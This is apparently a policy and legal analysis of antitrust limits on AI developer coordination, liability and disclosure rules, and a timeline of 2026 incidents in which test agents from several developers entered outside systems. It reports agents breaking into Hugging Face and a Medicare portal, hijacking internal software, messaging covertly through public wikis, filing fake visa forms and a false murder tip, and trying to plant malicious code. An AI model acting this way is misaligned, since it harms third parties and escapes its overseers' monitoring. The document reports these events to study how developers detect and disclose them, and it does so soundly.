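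A waiver from these agencies would also offer only partial protection. The agencies can promise not to sue, and the Justice Department can review a proposed project in advance, but state attorneys general and customers could still sue. Private claims can far exceed official penalties. The European Commission fined a group that bought ethylene, a raw material for plastics, €260 million for coordinating on price, and by mid-2026 sellers were reportedly claiming more than €10 billion in damages.

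Only legislation gives firm protection from private suits. One existing statute, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, comes close to what Amodei wants. It gives companies an antitrust defence for carrying out a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. But the Attorney General must approve the agreement and officials must supervise it, so this would be much more formal than a waiver for some conversations.

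A new exemption faces opposition from enforcers and legislators. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one that let the most powerful companies collaborate. A narrower proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, reportedly added to a defence bill, would exempt the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. As Kitson describes it, the proposal would not cover an agreement on the pace of training. It might cover a developer's report on its own escaped agent, depending on how the bill defines a cyberattack.

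### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. The complaint's main evidence is a set of public statements from 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded with support. It also cites the July letter by AI company employees about competitive pressure.

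The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. This position is consistent with antitrust law, which generally protects joint appeals to government. The July letter was such an appeal, so it is a weak basis for liability.

The subscribers may have difficulty proving an agreement. Executives who endorse an essay have not necessarily committed their companies to anything, and in the same exchange Altman described work that OpenAI could begin without an exemption. OpenAI's pause in August came before the essay and after its own security failure, so it is poor evidence of an agreement made in September. Private messages among the companies could change this assessment. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost.

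The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that by 16 November the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. That ruling did not settle whether the alleged slowdown was illegal.

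Even a weak case can make developers less candid with each other. If it survives early motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, including messages between rivals' safety teams. A lawyer who expects this may tell engineers to stop writing to their counterparts, even though the lawsuit does not challenge sharing information about security flaws.

### The Accord's meetings and the planned standards body

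The White House Accord's promise of meetings gives its signatories no immunity from antitrust law. As a voluntary agreement, the Accord cannot amend the Sherman Act, and the President's approval of the meetings does not make everything the companies agree there lawful. In 1940, the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, holding that federal officials' knowledge or tacit approval of their joint buying programme gave them no immunity.

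Official involvement still helps in practice, because a published agenda, minutes and a government lawyer at meetings make it harder for companies to discuss release dates and easier for them to prove later that they did not. But a developer that wants protection in court would need to use a statute, such as the Defense Production Act, and follow its procedure.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that people familiar with the matter told CNN the talks grew out of a July essay by Hassabis. Hassabis proposed a body that would test advanced models before release, with industry funding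 and government oversight.

Other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives its intended name. As of late September, the body was still only a plan.

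The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA operates under a federal statute, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its rules. A private body without government oversight would lack this legal backing. It would also have to avoid harming competitors outside the group. In 1982 the Supreme Court held a mechanical engineers' society liable after people connected with a leading manufacturer used the society's safety code to cast doubt on a rival's boiler device.

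CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Open membership, published procedures and a right of appeal would partly address his objection. They would also help the body qualify for the research act's limit on damages, which covers standards organisations that work this way but not the companies that take part in them.

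### Why candour is costly in court

Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. That information can help prevent the next incident, but it is just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor.

Suppose an agent copies patient records from a clinic's server on 12 May. The developer's report says that engineers noticed a broken network filter on 3 May but didn't fix it until 20 May because repairs would have interrupted training. To win a negligence claim, the clinic must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. The report supplies most of the evidence for both. If it had said only that the developer "resolved a configuration issue", the clinic and other developers with the same filter would have learned very little from it.

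American courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. They usually exclude evidence of later repairs when it is offered to prove negligence, so that defendants are not afraid to fix things, but the rule does not reliably protect the investigation that led to the repairs. Lawyers' advice is privileged, although the underlying facts are not, and sharing privileged advice with a competitor can end the protection. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged for the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. Rulings like this give companies a reason to keep written findings brief.

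### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The FTC can compel companies it pursues for misleading consumers to produce documents. If a developer told customers that its test agents could not reach the internet, an internal message showing that engineers knew they could would support a deception claim.

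The inquiry could make developers more or less candid. Engineers may write less, and lawyers may review more of what they write. But a developer that expects investigators to find an incident in its logs gains less by concealing it, and may prefer to report it first. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. It typically seeks an order governing future conduct, with penalties for breaking it. The agency could encourage disclosure by stating publicly that it will count prompt reports in a company's favour.

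On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force will write guidance on prosecutions and on evaluating companies' compliance measures. That guidance could give credit for voluntary reports, but until it is published, a developer cannot know how much a report will help or hurt.

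### The November offer of leniency

In October, Jay Clayton, who heads the White House task force, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk. At a closed meeting on 12 November, however, the task force urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents over the next 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious ones.

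A search through early December found no published text of this recommendation. The available account comes from the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, which relayed a Bloomberg report quoting an unnamed official. The official said the agencies' existing standards for acting after cyber incidents may be out of date and may discourage companies from sharing important information. The agencies could extend the limits beyond 12 months.

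This falls well short of a full safe harbour. The account describes a non-binding request to agencies, and federal agencies cannot protect a developer from state authorities, foreign governments or private plaintiffs, so the clinic could still sue. It is also unclear whether the limits would apply to an agent that breaks its operator's rules without breaching anyone's security, or to a developer that waits months before reporting.

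If the promise covers only enforcement during the next 12 months, a company that reports now could face penalties after the promise expires, which the agencies may not intend. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek civil penalties, so they could still act in 2031 on an incident from December 2026. To prevent this, the agencies would need to guarantee that any report made during the 12 months remains protected afterwards.

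Critics had opposed special treatment for AI companies before the meeting. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued in September that existing law could deal with dangerous or defective products and contained no exception for AI. Leniency also puts victims at risk, since a careless developer could avoid punishment by reporting promptly. An agency could reduce that risk by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. It would not use the report as evidence, but could still bring a case based on the victim's logs. It could also deny protection to developers that concealed an incident or failed to warn those affected.

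### Trade secrets

American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and the secrecy gives it economic value. A training method or an unannounced schedule can qualify. A developer that sends such information to a rival that has no duty to keep it confidential may lose the protection permanently, but a contract such as the Frontier Model Forum's can preserve it.

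Reporting to a government is safer for developers than publishing, because confidential information given to governments has some legal protection. A federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, and agencies can refuse public requests for confidential business information. California exempts the incident reports it receives from its public records law. These protections also keep useful lessons from outside researchers unless the government releases a summary.

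An incident report may also contain other parties' confidential information. If an agent copied a hospital's files, the logs that show other developers how it got in may include patient data and the hospital's passwords. The developer would have to remove these before sharing the logs, so confidentiality may be a legitimate reason for delay.

Employees who want to report an incident themselves have limited legal protection. Federal trade secret law protects a person who confidentially tells an official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. A near miss may not involve any violation, so the company could still sue an engineer who reports one without permission.

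### Companies that sell shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus for a public share offering on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They include lawsuits over harm caused by Anthropic's models and the possibility that a model gains access to other organisations' systems. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the filing also discloses the FTC's inquiry and cases in which models escaped testing.

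Investors can sue if a prospectus contains a false statement or omits a fact needed to avoid misleading them. Describing a risk as merely possible can be misleading if it has already occurred. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue such a claim against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned of possible privacy problems without revealing one it had found. Securities law can lead a developer to disclose incidents it would rather keep quiet, but only if they matter to investors, and a break-in at a small charity might not matter to investors in a trillion-dollar company.

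The SEC's four-day disclosure rule for serious cyber incidents covers threats to a company's own systems and data, so an agent that breaks into somebody else's website would not normally trigger it. Before a share offering, companies also limit what they say in public, because regulators may treat unusual publicity as an attempt to promote the shares. The rules are more lenient toward factual information that a company regularly releases to customers or suppliers, so a developer that already publishes incident reports on a schedule faces less risk than one that starts just before it goes public. Clubic reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in the summer, which gave it a reason to settle its reporting framework early.

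Notice of training runs raises a securities-law problem once a company has listed its shares. A six-week delay to the next model could affect the share price, so anyone who hears of it privately must not trade on it. Some likely recipients are shareholders. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral. SEC rules restrict selective disclosure to shareholders who are likely to trade, but allow it if they agree to keep the information confidential. Announcing the delay to everyone at once, as Anthropic did on 30 November, avoids the problem.

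A public announcement can still raise an antitrust question if it depends on what competitors do. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used an analyst call to tell a rival how the two companies might end a price war. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus to mean that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic would pace development only if the whole industry did. That general statement is far from an offer to a particular rival, but a developer would come much closer to making one if it told investors that it would postpone its next run for as long as a named competitor did the same.

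## Who told whom, and when, in the incidents of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all admitted in 2026 that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, despite the legal risks of admitting it. Several of these incidents are dated precisely enough to separate how long the developer took to find the incident from how long it then took to tell those affected. A voluntary commitment or legal duty to report mainly reduces the delay in telling those affected, since a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

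The numbers in brackets count days, from the event to the developer's discovery of it and from that discovery to the notice.

| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Affected party told | Government told | Public told | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (7) | 20 July (0) | European authorities, date unknown | 16 July | Hugging Face |
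| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54) | 10 September (29) | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI: German wiki | May | Weeks before 4 September | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI: Wikimedia | Partly May, other dates unknown | Unknown | Wikimedia found it | Unknown | 5 October | Wikimedia |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July (at least 85 for the earliest) | 27 July (3), with one not yet reached | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
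| Anthropic: fourth organisation | January | August (at least 182) | By 9 September | Unknown | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: State Department forms | August (year uncertain) and May 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October | The press and the department |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September (72) | 7 October (9) | City police 7 October, White House by 9 October | 9 October | Philadelphia police |
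| Google: three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | The press |
| Meta: one company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By early September | Unknown |

The Medicare break-in happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gets 84 days by counting from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. It is also unclear in which year most of the visa applications were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the 20 to August 2025, while TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, relaying Axios, gives the month without a year. Anthropic therefore found them either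 within two months or after more than a year.

Much less is public about Google and Meta. A Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, and Google confirmed the incident in September after a press report. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions only that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test.

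### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face told the public about the attack on its systems before anyone knew whose agents had carried it out. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and promised to contact any partners or customers whose data had been affected. It had not yet identified the model powering the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

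According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to 16 July. OpenAI's report also describes an alarm on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI that had no apparent link to Hugging Face.

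The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its intruder had taken them, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies concluded that they were probably looking at the same event, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

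OpenAI made that call before it knew that it was at fault. It had little more than a list of credentials, but this was enough because Hugging Face had the rest of the evidence. A company that waited until it could give a full account would have had to reconstruct the attack without Hugging Face's evidence.

OpenAI's detection was worse than the seven days it took to find the attack suggest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. OpenAI told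 the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It took OpenAI 55 days from 26 May to grasp how serious the problem was. Also on 26 May, agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but if it had noticed and reported the activity, Hugging Face would have had more than six weeks' warning that OpenAI's agents were active on its site.

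JFrog, by contrast, heard about the flaw in its software within a day. Software companies have long had a routine for reporting flaws to one another, which may explain the speed. In July 2026, AI developers had no such routine for telling another company that their agents had been using its service without permission.

### The email to Services Australia

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a large review of its models' past activity, which uncovered the Medicare break-in. Information Age reconstructed the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, for another 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that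 it was "validating and investigating the facts".

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, to a public address for reporting security problems. It described a "security vulnerability", explained what the model had done on the server, and offered to brief the agency's security staff. It also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, later admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

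Staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day, 88 days after the break-in. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on 24 September while he was in New York, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified the government was also unacceptable.

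OpenAI had used the kind of address security researchers normally use to report flaws. Researchers usually report only that a flaw exists, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already used one to break in. The agency handled the message much like any other tip and initially marked the incident as low-impact. A phone call to the agency's head of security, or a subject line that mentioned a break-in, might have saved several days.

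The government was responsible for part of the remaining silence. On 18 September, Gallagher's staff noticed that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents, and worried that it might disclose this one too. The agency's head of security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to put nothing in the public domain "without mutual agreement". The agency had reason to want time, since it was still searching its logs and repairing the code. But the portal had already been offline for three days, so publication could no longer help anyone break into it.

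The six incidents appeared alongside OpenAI's new disclosure framework on 16 September, without the Medicare break-in, which the company had documented more than a month earlier. Tom's Hardware attributes the omission to the framework's "Slow Track" for cases that affect an outside party, for which OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". It is reasonable to tell the victim before the public, but the track gives the loosest deadline to the cases with the most serious consequences for others.

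### The Australian inquiry

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI and Anthropic at a hearing in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He added that OpenAI needed to use the right channels so that several parts of a government hear at once.

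Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. The company deserves some credit for reporting something it could probably have kept to itself. If so, the Australian government also had no independent way to make the company report sooner.

The Australian case also shows that early information can be incomplete. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said OpenAI's agents had taken only public information from three other government websites. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, including some non-public data. A first notice therefore needs to include how far the search has got. The government is considering a compulsory reporting scheme for AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome one. Anthropic's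 head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had not found any similar case in Australia.

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face within a day of its alarm, but a few weeks later it took at least 29 days to contact Services Australia. In July the attack was already public, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence, while in August nobody outside the company knew about the Medicare incident. This fits the theory of disclosure, in which a company stays quiet about bad news if outsiders cannot tell that the news exists. But by August OpenAI was also dealing with many cases at once, which would have slowed its response to each one. The dates are consistent with either explanation.

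### Anthropic's widening search

Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity evaluations on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all such evaluations the same day, after seeing signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified break-ins at three organisations, and on Monday it notified them and Irregular, the partner that had built the test environments. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

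The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, so Anthropic took roughly three months or more to find it, then three days, including a weekend, to send the notices. The company said both it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

Such events are hard to find by spot checks. Six of the 141,006 runs in the review were involved in the break-ins. If Anthropic had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, it would have needed to read about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total. A developer that wants to catch rare events has to search nearly all its runs, which in practice means having AI models do most of the reading.

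Anthropic's first search missed a batch of records from tests that also had internet access. In a later assessment, the company explained that it had relied on an automated search because of the volume of material and its wish to disclose quickly. It came across the missed batch in August and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and selected 9.2 million for closer examination, according to The Next Web. Anthropic published these findings on 9 September and said that it had notified all affected parties.

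Anthropic was probably right to tell the three organisations in July, even though its count was less complete then. They would have gained nothing by waiting until September for a more complete one.

After finding no more incidents as serious as the break-ins, Anthropic looked for milder cases, in which a model had used real websites in ways nobody intended. In late September it found the visa applications and the false murder tip. It informed the State Department on 8 October. A department official said nobody had broken into the department's systems, and a spokesman put the number of applications at 20, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

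At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the form went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic said the model had been carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and that its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the company ended this testing process and added an extra check. Company representatives met police officials the day after the notice.

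The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. Telling the police on the day of discovery would have shortened the delay by nine days, which might have mattered a great deal if a detective had been following up the tip. Closer monitoring of the tests could have shortened it by far more.

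The police department announced the incident on the morning of 9 October, and Anthropic released its report later that day. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic left out the names of outside organisations at the request of some of them. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House task force, which heard about the incidents that Friday, called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government systems.

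### Incidents that outsiders revealed

OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German programming wiki with posts. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, which relays a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had learned about the episode weeks before it became public. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, credits the discovery to four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who published it on 4 September.

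In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) criticised the company for staying quiet. Of the incidents with known dates, this is the clearest case of outsiders telling the public about agents' conduct that the developer already knew about. The embarrassment seems to have had an effect, since OpenAI published its disclosure framework 12 days later.

That same week in September, OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. The Next Web points out that researchers then reported at least ten more sites that OpenAI's agents had used and the company had not disclosed. OpenAI sent its email to Australia at about the same time. A company can sincerely support a rule that it is failing to keep, and may even want the rule because its own procedures are not working, so its support is poor evidence that it already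 does what the rule would require.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated for itself whether agents, particularly OpenAI's, had affected its sites too. On 5 October it announced that OpenAI's agents had made unapproved edits, mostly in test areas that ordinary readers don't see, and had sent its services millions of automated requests. The traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). OpenAI thanked the foundation for its findings but said its own review had not yet verified a link to the outage, as Mint's *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage* reports.

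Wikimedia found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or data. It complained mainly about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity", as Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, is quoted saying in Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*. She asked that AI companies at least make their agents easy for website owners to identify. A victim that has to find an incident itself does the developer's work at its own expense, and most website owners have far fewer engineers than Wikimedia.

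OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an AI research laboratory, separately recorded agents presumably linked to OpenAI making a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website. Digital Trends' *Wikipedia says rogue OpenAI agents attacked its platforms and hammered its servers* reports that in June OpenAI's agents flooded a United Nations website with search requests.

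On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported the incident in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project during a test the institute itself was running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5, which the institute had deliberately connected to the internet. The institute also held the records. A norm that requires disclosure only from the company that trained the model would miss incidents like this, in which someone else is operating it.

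### Where the time went

Detection took up most of the delay in every incident with usable dates. It took up to 54 of the 83 days in the Medicare case, 72 of the 81 in Philadelphia, and at least 85 of at least 88 for the earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic found in July. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. The legal deadlines start only after discovery, so even perfect compliance would not have shortened most of the delay.

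Searching the records of past runs is expensive. OpenAI said, either to the Australian inquiry's members or in an announcement shortly before the hearing, that it was spending more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, to search about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors. The Next Web doubts that many other developers could manage a search on Anthropic's scale. But a smaller developer has fewer records to search, and much of the expense comes from reviewing months of unexamined runs. A company that checks each run as it finishes still pays to read the records, but it can stop a misbehaving agent before it moves on to another website.

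When a developer is slow to detect incidents, its rivals are also less likely to catch a broken promise, which makes cheating more attractive in the repeated game. If developers published the date each search ended, rivals could more easily tell concealment from a search that had not yet happened.

### One disclosure led to another

Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July prompted much of what followed. OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, and Anthropic began its search on 23 July. OpenAI then found the Medicare break-in through its own review, and Wikimedia investigated after hearing about other affected websites. Eight of the ten incidents in the table began before 16 July, but none was public before that day.

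OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and the credentials it found would have led it to Hugging Face the next day even if Hugging Face had said nothing. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have told the public so quickly if Hugging Face, the victim, had not already done so.

Anthropic had a choice about whether to disclose, because no victim or journalist is known to have been investigating it. It may have judged that admitting a break-in would be less damaging once a competitor had admitted a worse one. In its July post, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own incidents differed, including that it had found them through a proactive review. It also urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews.

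Disclosure did bring legal and regulatory pressure. The Pulse of NH reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, a case OpenAI calls completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers both OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet Anthropic continued to publish less serious cases in October, after these pressures had begun. It may have wanted to be candid, or expected the agencies it had just notified to go public anyway, as the Philadelphia police did.

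### What METR and Redwood examined

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to analyse the Hugging Face incident. They published a 91-page report on 26 August, and OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their report concentrates on how the agents worked together.

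Those dates cover the attack but exclude nearly everything that bears on disclosure. The warning signs of May and June and the compromise found on 5 July came before that period, and Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's alarm and the call on 20 July came after it. The outside report could therefore check OpenAI's account of what its agents did, but not whether the company should have recognised the danger sooner or told anyone about it. To its credit, OpenAI described the warning signs in its own report.

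OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings. CrowdStrike was one of the experts retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement that can help keep an expert's work out of court. An investigator who works for a company's lawyers is less free to tell the public what it found than one who publishes separately, as METR and Redwood did.

Anthropic discussed a broader arrangement with METR for its own break-ins. METR would see all the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did, and would be able to run the models concerned. Anthropic was still planning this review in late August. While assembling material for it, staff had already found a batch of records that the company's own search had missed, which led them to the January break-in.

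### Incidents missing from the record

The table includes only incidents that were discovered and then made public, so it cannot show how often agents break into other people's systems or how often developers keep quiet about it.

In July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Later admissions by Google and Meta make a common problem more likely, but they do not show how often it occurs. Even Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 applies only to one kind of test at that company, and Anthropic's first search left out a batch of records that contained another break-in.

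The companies with the most incidents in the table also described the largest searches. SpaceXAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear in the table. Their agents may have behaved well, or the companies may not have searched, or they may have found something and not disclosed it. Judging developers by their number of published incidents would therefore make those that searched hardest look worse than those that said nothing.

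Hugging Face is the only affected organisation in the table known to have detected an intrusion itself soon after it happened. Wikimedia investigated after others had come forward. The Philadelphia police, Services Australia and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into learned what had happened from the developer.

The table also leaves out many private notices. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and only a few of them appear in the table. Developers may therefore be notifying affected parties much more often than the public can see, although outsiders cannot check how quickly.

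The known delays are also biased, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found yet. Suppose a developer has one incident at the start of each month from January to September, and each is equally likely to be found after one month or after twelve. On 1 October, the public would know only about those found after one month, so the average delay would seem to be one month, when the true average is six and a half.

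That bias makes detection look faster than it is. *bzh.life*'s September report called Google's May incident the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic had already disclosed break-ins from January and April. On the other hand, the big searches from July to September found old incidents that nobody had been looking for when they happened. If developers now check their agents' runs continuously, they should find new incidents sooner than they found these.

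## Evidence from arms control, aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and software security

The 2026 incidents involve a handful of companies over less than a year. Other fields have decades of experience with advance notice, deconfliction and incident reports, and both GovAI's brief and Singapore's proposed pilot draw on that experience. None closely resembles AI development, but each helps to test what leads parties to follow a norm, such as whether they can see each other's conduct or whether anyone can punish them for withholding information.

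### Notice of missile launches

For the first few minutes of flight, a missile test can look like an attack. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile. Russian forces went on alert, and aides readied President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction* (Maitre, 2023) notes that Russia's foreign ministry failed to forward the notice to the services that needed it. In 2026, OpenAI's email to Services Australia similarly failed to reach the people who needed it.

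In May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which are staffed offices in the two capitals. It stays valid for four days, so a short postponement needs no second notice. The 1988 agreement does not require the sender to name the type of missile, but a later treaty added that requirement.

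*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found no reported disruption in the agreement's history. Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, in February 2023, but says it kept sending launch notices. The treaty expired in February 2026, and neither side has since accused the other of failing to give notice. Most compliance data are confidential, so the evidence of compliance is largely the absence of complaints. That absence is stronger evidence here than in most fields, because both countries have satellites and radars that would detect an unannounced launch within minutes, and either would have good reason to protest.

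The sender benefits too, because an unannounced launch could provoke a response against its own territory. In the repeated game described earlier, the delay before discovery is close to zero, so the sender gains almost nothing by cheating.

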